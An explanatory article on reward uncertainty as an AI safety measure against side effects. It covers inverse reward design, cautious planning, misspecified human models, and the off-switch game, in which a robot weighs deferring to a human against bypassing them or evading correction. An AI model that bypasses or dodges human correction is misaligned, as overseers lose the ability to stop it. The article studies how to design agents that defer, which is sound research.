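# Reward uncertainty as a safeguard against unanticipated side effects

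## What did the 2016 proposal say, and what does it assume?

Reward uncertainty is a proposed safeguard for artificial agents, which are programs or robots that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. The designer gives the agent a probability distribution over the goals the designer might have had in mind, rather than one fixed goal. The hope is that an agent unsure of what people value will leave alone the things nobody told it about.

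The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A reward function assigns a number to each state or outcome, and the agent tries to maximize the total. The true reward would capture everything the designer cares about, but in practice the designer writes a proxy reward, which may leave things out. A side effect is a change the agent makes to the world that is not part of its task, and the ones that matter here are mostly harmful.

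*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The reward depends only on moving the box, so the robot will break the vase if the route through it is even slightly quicker. A reward function gives no value to anything it leaves out, even if the designer cares about it. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such disruption in advance.

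### The paragraph on reward uncertainty

Amodei and colleagues listed five approaches to side effects. The last, reward uncertainty, got a single paragraph. Its premise is that the environment already suits human preferences fairly well, so "a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good". The agent should therefore start with a prior (the probabilities it assigns to possible true rewards before seeing any evidence) that reflects this. Such an agent might have a reason to avoid large effects, including ones no one had thought to forbid.

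In the paragraph, Amodei and colleagues named one difficulty, which is choosing a baseline (the state or course of events against which to measure a change). For the baseline, they suggested a conservative policy already known to be reliable.

The 2016 paper gives no formula for the prior and reports no experiment with it. It describes all its remedies for badly specified rewards as "preliminary ideas that have not been fully fleshed out". It does sketch a test for side effects in general, in which an agent in a toy world must move a block among many vases. The vases are rearranged every episode, and the test is whether the agent learns to avoid them without being told to.

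The premise concerns changes that are *very* bad or *very* good, but the prior only makes bad changes more likely than good ones. If bad changes are common but mild, and good ones are rare but enormous, the average change is an improvement, and an agent that goes by averages will make changes. The prior therefore has to make change bad on average, counting size as well as frequency.

### When uncertainty changes behaviour

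Averages matter because uncertainty about reward, taken alone, does nothing. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a short proof. Fix a policy, meaning a rule for which action to take in each state. The policy determines how often the agent can expect to visit each state, with later visits counting for less. The policy's value is the reward of each state multiplied by those expected visits and added up:

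V = w · R

Here R lists the reward for each state, and w lists the discounted visits to each state. The visits depend on the policy and on how the world works, but not on R. So when R is uncertain, the expected value of a policy is w · E[R], the same value it would have if the reward were known to be E[R]. This holds for every policy, so an agent that maximizes expected value over the distribution chooses the same policy as one that is certain of the mean reward.

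*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a study of when a robot will let a person switch it off, called this equivalence well known and pointed out that it requires the agent to have no way of learning more about its reward. The equivalence also requires the agent to maximise expected value. Reward uncertainty can therefore make a difference in three ways: the prior can be skewed so that the mean itself changes, the agent can be averse to risk, or the agent can have a chance to learn more.

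Suppose the short route earns 10 and breaks the vase, while the long route earns 8 and leaves it whole. The agent does not know what breaking the vase is worth to its owners. If +6 and −6 are equally likely (perhaps the owners hate the vase), the mean is 0. The short route's expected value is still 10, so the agent breaks the vase, just as it would if it were certain that the breakage didn't matter.

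If the prior is instead skewed, with a 75% chance of −6 and a 25% chance of +6, the mean effect of breaking the vase is −3. The short route is then worth 7, so the agent takes the long route. A slight skew would not be enough, because the expected loss from breaking the vase must exceed the 2 points lost by taking the detour. With these numbers, the chance of −6 has to be more than two-thirds.

Risk aversion works even when the odds are equal. Under worst-case planning, the agent chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward across the plausible reward functions. The short route then counts as 10 − 6 = 4 and the long route still counts as 8, so the agent takes the long route. It would do the same if the chance of −6 were 1%, as long as that possibility still counted as plausible. The choice therefore depends on which reward functions count as plausible. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell,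 Milli and colleagues, 2017) addressed that question by treating the written reward as evidence about the true one and planning cautiously over the rewards that remained possible.

Learning more can protect the vase even without skewed odds or a cautious agent. Suppose the odds are equal again, and the agent can ask the owners about the vase, which lowers its reward by 1. If they would be glad to see it go, the agent takes the short route and earns 16. If they want to keep it, the agent goes round and earns 8. The average is 12, or 11 after subtracting 1 for asking, which is more than the agent expects from either route without asking. Asking would be worthwhile as long as it lowered the reward by less than 2. But it only helps if the answer could change the agent's route. If breaking the vase were worth only +1 or −1, the agent would have no reason to ask, because the short route would earn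 11 or 9, better than 8 in either case.

The agent could also learn what the vase is worth after choosing its route. Suppose it will learn this without losing any reward, and could still go back and break the vase. Going round keeps both options open, so it earns 8 now plus an even chance of a further 6, for an expected total of 11, compared with 10 for breaking the vase at once.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, proved a general version of this. In their model the designer reveals the true reward at some later time, and until then the agent learns nothing about it. The best the agent can do in the meantime is to trade the mean reward against its ability to do well later under whichever reward turns out to be true. If the chance of the revelation at each step is p, the agent should act as if each state were worth

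(1 − p) × (mean reward of the state) + p × (average of the best total obtainable from that state)

where the average runs over the possible true rewards, and the agent discounts the future somewhat more steeply than before. As p shrinks towards zero the second term disappears and only the mean is left, which is Ramachandran and Amir's result again. One simplification deserves notice: p does not depend on anything the agent does. The agent in this model cannot dodge the correction, and a real one might.

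### A skewed prior is a penalty on change

The skewed prior is the route proposed in the 2016 paragraph, and it is the least distinctive of the three. If the agent gives breaking the vase a 75% chance of being worth −6 and a 25% chance of being worth +6, the average is a penalty of 3, and a designer could get the same behaviour by writing that penalty directly. More generally, the mean of a prior over change is the task reward minus some amount for each departure from the baseline. That is an impact penalty, the first remedy on the 2016 list. The probabilities may be a sensible way to decide how large the penalty should be, but they do not make the agent behave differently from one that just has the penalty.

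The designer also cannot avoid the need for a baseline by leaving it out of the prior. Suppose the agent treats the reward of every state as an independent draw from the same distribution, which is the usual way to represent having no knowledge of the rewards. Every state then has the same mean reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer the room as it is to a wrecked one. For the agent to expect that change is probably bad, the prior has to specify the baseline from which change is measured.

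So the prior has the same difficulties that Amodei and colleagues had already found with impact penalties. The simplest baseline is the state in which the agent started, but an agent that minimises its distance from that state will also resist changes from every other source, including natural processes and other people's actions. A better baseline might be what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, which separates its own effects from everyone else's. But doing nothing is not always passive, since a robot that stops while carrying a heavy box may cause the accident the baseline was supposed to prevent. They therefore proposed starting from a policy known to be safe, if not very good at the task, and improving on it. The measure of distance is also a problem, because a spinning fan can count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on how the designer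 represents the state.

Six years later, Turner and colleagues wrote that choosing the baseline for a side-effect penalty was still more of an art than a science.

### Does the state of the world reflect what people want?

The premise that people have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves is easier to examine. If it is true, an agent should be able to learn what people want from those surroundings. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that does this.

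The algorithm assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting in the environment for some number of steps before the robot arrives, and that she usually chose actions that served her preferences. For each candidate reward, it calculates the probability that Alice would have left the world in the state the robot finds, summing over all the histories that could have led there. It then picks the reward that makes this state most probable, after allowing for a prior that favours small weights. If Alice had plenty of chances to break a vase and the vase is still whole, rewards that penalise broken vases make that outcome more probable than rewards that ignore them. The robot then plans to maximise a weighted sum of the inferred reward and the one its designer wrote.

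Shah and colleagues compared this method with three others in small simulated worlds. The first used the written reward alone. The second added a penalty for any departure from the features of the starting state. The third added a penalty based on relative reachability, which applies when a change leaves fewer states reachable than doing nothing would have.

| Environment | Written reward alone | Penalty on any departure | Relative reachability | Inference from the state |
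|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to a door | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, with no written reward | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Train needing batteries, mentioned in the reward | succeeds | only if the penalty is small | only if the penalty is small | succeeds |
| Train needing batteries, omitted from the reward | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
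| Vase far from Alice's own path | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

The toy train shows the problem with using the starting state as a baseline. The train's movement along its track counts as change, so the robot with the departure penalty immediately breaks the train to hold it in place. The apples and batteries show a different weakness. Alice had been picking apples and supplying the train with batteries, and she would have liked the robot to continue. A penalty on change doesn't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones, and neither does a prior that treats all change as probably bad.

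The inference fails in the far-away vase case. Alice started in a corner from which no sensible route to her goal went near the vase. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the algorithm gives broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot breaks the vase on its way to a different goal. The failure goes away if the algorithm does not know where Alice started and treats every starting state as equally likely, because some of those starts would have sent her past the vase. Still, people leave no evidence about damage they never had a chance to cause, and a capable machine may have many chances to cause it. As a larger example, Shah and colleagues noted that their method would not infer that people want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, because it does so in spite of what people have done.

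These results give the premise only limited support. The experiments use gridworlds built to bring out the method's properties, with a hand-written list of features and full knowledge of how the world works. Alice's preferences shaped the state because the researchers set it up that way. The experiments show that *if* people have shaped a place to their liking, a robot can learn a good deal from its state about what to leave alone.

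They also provide little information about uncertainty, because the robot acts on a single best guess at Alice's reward. Shah and colleagues also tried an algorithm that samples from the whole posterior (the probability of each possible reward given the evidence), but they averaged the samples. They found this procedure slower and noisier, and left risk-averse uses of the distribution to later work.

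### Random changes and competent ones

The other half of the premise concerns random changes, which a capable agent does not make. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares an agent whose behaviour carries no information about the world or anyone's preferences with an agent that understands the world perfectly but pursues an objective carrying no information about those preferences. A humanoid robot running on an untrained neural network falls over and is useless and harmless. A superintelligent robot maximising the output of an untrained network would rearrange the world into whatever state scored well, and people would be unlikely to survive.

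The finding that random behaviour is safe is better read as a refinement of the 2016 premise than as a contradiction of it. Random actions mostly achieve nothing, whereas a random outcome, drawn from everything a powerful agent could bring about, is almost certain to be far worse than the present. An agent needs competence to bring about such outcomes.

Their main theorem puts a floor under the information a safe objective must contain. Let V† be the lowest expected true reward that counts as safe. Let ε be a number slightly above the true reward that comes of competently pursuing an uninformed objective. Let p be the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it chose. If an agent that maximises the proxy is to reach V†, the information that the proxy carries about the true reward, measured in bits, must be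 at least

(1 / p) × D(V† ‖ ε)

where D measures how different a coin that lands heads with probability V† is from one that does so with probability ε. The floor rises as safe outcomes become rarer and as particular outcomes become harder to guarantee, since the designer then has to supply fallbacks.

The size of the floor in practice is much less clear. Marklund and colleagues suggested that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a workable plan might need millions or billions of fallbacks. But D depends on how many bits it takes to locate *some* safe outcome, which can be far fewer than it takes to describe one in full. With V† at 0.5, ε at 0.01 and p at one in a million, the floor is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Those values are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

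The theorem seems to cover an agent that is uncertain about its reward and maximises the mean, if the agent learns nothing more. This is an inference from the proof, since Marklund and colleagues did not discuss the 2016 proposal. They first proved the result for proxies that equal the mean of the true reward given the designer's information, then showed that replacing any other proxy with that mean never lowers the expected true reward. Averaging is therefore the best case in their model, and the floor still applies to it.

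The theorem's model cannot represent the 2016 proposal's skewed prior. It treats the rewards of different outcomes as independent draws from one distribution, so an outcome's resemblance to the present is no evidence that it is good. (An extension allows groups of outcomes to share a reward, but the groups are still independent.) The theorem also requires that the proxy, given the true reward, carry no information about the environment, whereas a penalty on departures from what would have happened anyway depends on that information. The theorem may therefore not apply if the designer can supply a sound baseline, but it does apply to the averaged reward that the designer is left with otherwise.

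Marklund and colleagues discussed two mitigations. The first is to limit the agent's capability, either by keeping its policy close to a base policy or by stopping its training early. They proved that under mild conditions even a proxy with very little information can do some good if the agent optimises it gently enough, but a limited agent is also less useful. The second is to have the agent keep revising its objective by taking feedback, asking about outcomes it is unsure of, and learning from the environment what the designer wants. Their theorem assumes a reward specified once, before the agent learns about its environment, and they expected an agent that kept revising its objective to do better. They left open the conditions under which such revision would be enough to avert catastrophe.

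## How can an agent tell which parts of its reward to distrust?

An agent that doubted every part of its written reward equally would have no reason to do its task. It would be more useful if it trusted the reward on matters the designer had tried out and doubted it elsewhere. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, distinguishes the two by also using the setting the designer had in mind when writing the reward.

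"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer who wants a robot to reach a target across lawns and dirt paths. The proxy reward favours reaching the target and mildly discourages walking on grass. It omits lava because the designer never expected any, so a robot that takes the proxy literally will cross lava whenever that is the shortest way. Because the designer chose the proxy to work on a map of grass and dirt, it is good evidence of what the designer wants on those terrains but no evidence about lava.

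### From a written reward to a distribution over true ones

The method treats the reward of a route ξ as a weighted sum, w · φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) lists the route's features, such as the number of steps on each kind of terrain, and w lists a weight for each feature. The designer's proxy reward uses the weights w̃, while the true reward uses different weights that the robot does not know.

The robot begins by working out what the proxy would have made it do in the training environment, M̃. It assumes the designer expected a nearly optimal robot, one that takes each route with probability proportional to exp(w̃ · φ(ξ)). The average features of those routes are φ̃. The robot then calculates how likely the designer would have been to write this proxy if the true weights were w:

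P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃)

The product w · φ̃ is the true reward that the proxy earns in training, so the formula makes designers more likely to write proxies that work well there. The number β stands for the designer's skill. At zero, every proxy is equally likely, and at high values the designer nearly always writes one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z̃(w)

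P(w) is the prior, and Z̃(w) is the normalising constant, which sums exp(β w · φ̃) over every proxy the designer could have written. The robot cannot ignore Z̃(w), because it depends on w. Without it, the robot would favour weights that give every route a high reward, because those weights make the numerator large whatever the designer wrote. Z̃(w) is hard to compute because there may be infinitely many proxies, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each one to find its φ̃.

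Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One draws a finite sample of proxies, plans for each of them, and sums over the sample. They found that it helped to add the candidate w itself to the sum. The other replaces the sum over proxies with an integral over routes:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(w · φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

This turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. The robot proceeds as if the designer had given it β demonstrations with average features φ̃. β is larger when the robot assumes the designer is more skilled.

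### Why the robot learns nothing about lava

Suppose the designer could have written only two proxies, one that sends the robot along a dirt path and one that sends it across grass. The true reward is either 3 for the dirt path and 1 for the grass route, or the reverse. The designer writes the proxy for the dirt path. With β = 1, the probability of that choice is e³ / (e³ + e¹), or about 0.88, if the true reward favours dirt, and about 0.12 if it favours grass. If the two candidate rewards were equally likely beforehand, these are also their posterior probabilities.

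Each candidate can be split into two versions, one in which a step on lava is worth −10 and one in which it is worth +10. No training route crosses lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of the normalising constant. The likelihoods are therefore still 0.88 and 0.12, and lava is still as likely to be good as bad. The posterior on the lava weight equals the prior, provided the prior treats that weight as independent of the others.

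The caution must therefore come from the prior and the planner. The prior must include rewards under which lava is bad, and the planner must give those rewards more weight than their probability alone would. A robot that maximised expected reward would use the mean lava weight, which is zero here, and drive straight across. If the prior contained no negative lava weights, even a worst-case planner would have no reason to avoid lava. Inverse reward design adds a way to find out which weights the training setting left undetermined.

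### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small grid maps they called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured the share of test runs in which a robot entered lava, comparing a robot that followed the proxy literally with robots that combined inverse reward design and worst-case planning.

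In the easier conditions, the robot had a feature for each terrain, and the researchers picked the proxy at random. In one of these conditions, lava was new. In another, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test map one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The proxy used only one sensor, and the robot could not tell which from the proxy's training behaviour, so a cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised. In both conditions, robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally.

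The harder conditions had no lava feature. Each terrain produced noisy observations of 50 numbers each, and the designer intended rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the researchers fitted a linear proxy directly to 1,000 observations of the familiar terrains. The results were much like those with a lava feature. Many linear rewards agree about dirt, grass and the target but disagree about lava, and a worst-case planner acts on the ones that penalise it.

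In the other version, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy put weights on the labels. All the methods did much worse. The classifier had to give lava one of those three labels, and on a map with several lava cells it had a fair chance of calling at least one a target. Inference was also harder, because the robot had to explain behaviour based on labels in terms of raw observations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted the rates but gave no numbers, so the experiments are better evidence for the ranking of the methods than for the size of the gains.

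### Worst case over what, and compared with what?

To plan cautiously, the robot draws a sample of weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior. It can then look for the worst case over a whole route:

choose ξ to maximise minᵢ wᵢ · φ(ξ)

or separately at each time step:

choose ξ to maximise Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ · φ(sₜ)

where sₜ is the state at time t. Planning per step is more pessimistic, because the worst reward function can change from one step to the next. Suppose a route crosses one cell of lava and one of ice, both new to the robot. The sample contains two reward functions: one gives −5 for lava and +5 for ice, and the other does the opposite. Over the whole route the two cells cancel out under either reward function. Step by step, each cell counts as −5 and the route loses 10.

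Per-step planning kept the robot out of lava much more reliably than per-route planning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspected this was because the sample was small. A per-step planner is safe if one sampled reward function penalises lava and another penalises ice, whereas a per-route planner needs a single function that penalises every dangerous terrain on the map.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, suggested that this kind of planning may be too pessimistic. Their algorithms apply one reward function to the whole task, but they search all the reward functions consistent with an expert's behaviour, so the result does not depend on which ones happen to be sampled.

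Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Adding a constant to every feature makes no difference to an agent that maximises expected reward, but it can reverse the choice of a worst-case planner. An example from Huang and colleagues shows how much depends on the comparison. An expert takes the top of two routes, and two reward functions are consistent with that choice if the expert may fall up to 25 points short of the best:

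| | Top route | Bottom route | Bottom minus top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Reward B | 70 | 90 | +20 |
| Worst case | 70 | 90 | −10 |

An agent that compares total rewards takes the bottom route, because its worst case is 90, compared with 70 for the top route. With the same two reward functions, it would take the top route if it instead measured each route against the expert's, because the bottom route might score 10 points lower than that.

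Hadfield-Menell and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting a reference value cᵢ from the reward under each sampled wᵢ. They compared three choices:

- **The starting state.** Every sampled reward function gives the start a value of zero, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.
- **The average features from training.** The robot falls back on what the proxy would have led it to do in the training environment.
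- **All the available routes.** The reference is log ∫ exp(wᵢ · φ(ξ)) dξ, which roughly adjusts for how much reward the map offers under wᵢ.

The training features worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this was because the training and test maps were similar, so the robot could usually find a route like the ones from training. They expected the best choice to vary with the situation. The baseline problem from the 2016 proposal therefore returns, even though nobody has written a penalty on change.

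In the doctoral thesis *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) attributed the need for a reference point to approximate inference and expected perfect inference to remove it. The two-route example suggests otherwise, because even if the agent knew for certain that A and B were the only possibilities, its choice would still depend on the comparison.

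### The cost of avoiding everything unfamiliar

A robot that avoids lava because it has never seen any will also avoid a giant pot of gold if it has never seen one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised this objection themselves, and expected follow-up questions to the designer to resolve it.

More demonstrations can help too. Huang and colleagues kept every reward function under which the expert's behaviour was within ε of optimal, then chose the policy with the highest worst-case reward over that set. In one experiment, the expert acted on a 10 × 10 map with four kinds of terrain, and the agent then had to cross a 50 × 50 map that added a fifth. The agent avoided the new terrain completely and otherwise favoured the same terrains as the expert.

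In another experiment, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a blue block on one side of the track and a yellow block on the other. The agent did not know what passing either block would do. One expert had practised with only the blue block and steered away from it. After learning from that expert alone, the agent avoided both blocks and stayed in a narrow stretch near the centre. Huang and colleagues then added a second expert, who had practised with only the yellow block and had moved towards it. The agent then ranged further towards the yellow block. It had been cautious about that block out of ignorance, and one relevant demonstration was enough to remove the caution, but someone had to provide it.

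A different response is to make the caution adjustable. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, argued that planning only for unlikely disasters can produce absurd behaviour, such as a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. Their agent instead maximises

λ × (mean reward) + (1 − λ) × (average reward in the worst cases)

The "worst cases" are a fixed share of the posterior, such as the worst 5%, and the average reward over them is called conditional value at risk. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary expected reward, and setting it to 0 uses only the worst-case average.

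Unlike strict worst-case planning, averaging over the worst few percent of possibilities takes account of how likely they are. In the vase example, suppose the long route is worth 8 and the short route is worth 10 plus or minus 6, with only a 1% chance of the lower value. A worst-case planner still takes the long route. An agent with λ = 0 that averages over the worst 5% values the short route at 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 16 = 13.6 and takes it. If the same agent averaged over the worst 1%, it would take the long route. The designer still has to decide which possibilities to take seriously, but can do so by choosing a percentage.

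Brown and colleagues tested this on a factory that must decide whether to replace parts in ageing machines. Doing nothing was cheaper on average but carried a small risk of a very large cost. The agent that maximised mean reward never replaced anything. The most cautious agent always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes did so earlier. An agent between these extremes could give up a little average reward for a large improvement in the worst 1% of cases.

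The reference point also mattered here. In a gridworld, a demonstration suggested that white cells were better than red ones, but not by how much. When the most cautious agent compared total rewards, it took a quick shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might carry penalties too. When it compared its reward with that of the demonstrator, who had stepped only on white cells, it avoided red entirely.

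These tests used small problems, but *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extended the approach to tasks with continuous states and actions.

### When the true reward is not among the candidates

Cautious planning protects only against dangers captured by the reward functions the agent is considering. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that if Lavaland coded its terrains as red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would approximate the true reward. The posterior would then contain only wrong reward functions, and its worst case might not resemble the real danger. They noted that linear rewards were a key limitation but suggested no specific fix.

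The model of the designer can also be wrong, because the formula with β treats mistakes as random, while real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned to study systematic errors and to test the method on people. The 2021 thesis reports tests on people, using a version in which they write a separate proxy for each training environment and the robot multiplies the likelihoods.

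In one test, 30 people adjusted reward weights for five grid maps. Writing a separate proxy for each map took less time than writing one for all five, and it led to better behaviour on 100 new maps. Participants also found separate proxies easier to write, rating them 5.49 out of 7 on average, against 2.35 for the single proxy. A test with 60 people and a simulated robot arm gave similar results. However, participants could see the route they were supposed to produce, so the tests measured how well people tune weights, not what happens when they forget about lava. The robot also used the posterior mean, so the tests provide no evidence about worst-case planning.

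### When the model of the person is wrong

Learning from demonstrations depends even more directly on a model of human behaviour. The usual model is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's long-run value) and so takes better actions more often. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out which errors such models can tolerate, assuming unlimited data. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates none, but the Boltzmann model still finds the right optimal policies for anyone who takes the best actions most often and all other actions occasionally.

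Neither model is robust to errors in the discount rate, which is how much less the person values later rewards, or in the account of how actions change the world. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that small errors of these kinds are not guaranteed to have small effects, as they had presumed in 2023. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically. However small the error in the discount rate, the distance between the inferred and true rewards has no guaranteed bound below 0.5, a distance they describe as nearly orthogonal.

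Very different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. For example, any reward function can be changed by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount rate and Φ is any function of the state. Along a route these additions cancel, apart from an amount fixed by the starting state, so they do not affect what the person does. If the agent uses a slightly wrong γ, the additions no longer cancel completely, and because Φ can be arbitrarily large, the remainder can far outweigh the original reward.

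This result concerns what can be guaranteed and does not show that large errors are typical. Skalse and Abate noted that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, as long as the true one is kept. A good prior could help do this. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, were more optimistic. They also constructed small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors, but they identified conditions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the human model. Skalse and Abate objected that those conditions include a unique best-fitting reward function, which real problems usually lack, and a technical property that Hong and Bhatia had not shown to be common.

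Simulations suggest that the problem is practical as well as theoretical. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared reward inference using the correct model of an irrational person with inference that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a nearby reward because they cannot see a better one further away. An agent that assumes they can see both will conclude that the distant reward is not much better.

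The agent also cannot simply learn the human model from the same behaviour it uses to infer the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner looking for the simplest combination of reward and human model always has degenerate solutions available.

A wrong model can shift a cautious agent's posterior away from the true reward or make it too narrow. In Skalse and Abate's analysis, an error in β is harmless because unlimited data still gives the right ranking of policies, but when data is limited, the error affects how cautious the agent is. In the gridworld with red and white cells, Brown and colleagues used a fairly low β, which allowed for occasional mistakes by the demonstrator, and the cautious agent departed from the demonstration in one state. With a high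 β, it copied every demonstrated action. An agent that overestimates how reliably people act on their preferences will rule out too many reward functions, and worst-case planning cannot protect it against the ones it has ruled out.

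## Does uncertainty make an agent ask before it acts?

A person may still be able to correct an agent that has wrongly ruled out the true reward, provided the agent asks before acting or lets people stop it. Reward uncertainty could give the agent a reason to do both, because people know something about the reward that the agent does not.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a game between a human and a robot. At each step both players see the state of the world, both choose an action, and both receive the same reward:

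R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ is what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible values of θ and learns more by watching the human. Researchers call this a CIRL game, or an assistance game. The robot tries to maximise the human's reward without adopting the human's desires as its own, so a robot that watches someone make coffee should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee itself.

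Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as they would if nobody were watching, but in a CIRL game the human has a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. A human acting as if alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot would probably conclude that the human prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the pair is worth 0.02 less, but a robot that takes this as a sign of near-indifference will make 50 of each, worth 50.

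Amodei and colleagues listed CIRL separately from reward uncertainty, under multi-agent approaches to side effects. They reasoned that an agent doesn't need to avoid side effects that everyone likes. It needs to avoid harming other people's interests, so it has to understand them. A skewed prior makes an agent wary of change in general, even with nobody else around. With CIRL, the agent needs a person to supply information, but it can learn which changes are welcome. Amodei and colleagues thought that practical systems with a rich enough model of people were still a long way off.

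Hadfield-Menell later told the podcast AXRP that assistance games were "first and foremost" an analytical tool. In Hadfield-Menell's view, building the AI systems of the time as solutions to such games would not meaningfully reduce existential risk, because the systems' inference methods could not track the right kinds of uncertainty.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* applies this framework to a single decision. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three moves:

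- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which earns U.
- It can propose the action and wait. This earns U if the human allows it and 0 if the human switches the robot off.
- It can switch itself off, which earns 0.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. If the robot proposes the action first, a rational human allows it when U is +10 and switches the robot off when U is −10, so proposing is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is 4 more than acting at once.

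Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that proposing an action to a rational human is never worse than either of the other moves. The gain over the better of them is

min( P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] )

The first term is the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. In the example they are 6 and 4. The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad, because the human's choice gives the robot information about U. If the off switch were equally likely to trip for good and bad actions, as it would be if lightning tripped it, waiting would never beat the better of acting at once and switching off.

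The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If the chance that the action is good rises from 60% to 90%, acting is worth 8 and proposing is worth 9, so the gain is 1. At 99%, the gain is 0.1.

Human error further reduces the gain from proposing an action instead of taking it. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. If the robot's probability that the action is good is p, and p is at least one half, the gain from proposing is 10 × (1 − p − e). The robot's chance of being wrong if it acts is 1 − p, so it should wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong. At 60% certainty, it should wait even for a human who errs almost 40% of the time, but at 99% it should not wait for one who errs 2% of the time.

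Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a gentler kind of error, in which the human mostly errs when little is at stake. They assumed that the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is then

σ² × (responsiveness) − |μ| × P(correction)

Responsiveness is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises. P(correction) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Their example of a robot that should not wait is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has fairly little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler's use of an off switch would reveal little about the car's driving.

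A designer could make the robot defer more by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but it would then be less useful. In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Inducing it to wait reduced that value more when it had more actions to choose from.

### Choosing what to ask about

A household robot could disturb hundreds of objects, and most people would not want to answer a question about each one. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, developed a way for the robot to choose which questions to ask. The robot knows that it may change some features of its surroundings and must not change others. It treats every other feature as off limits until someone gives it permission.

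In the main example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet. The other routes all require opening a closed door and either moving one of two boxes or walking around them. The robot works out its best route under different combinations of permissions and ignores anything that none of those routes would change, such as a third box in another part of the building. It has no reason to ask about the boxes unless it is allowed to open the door.

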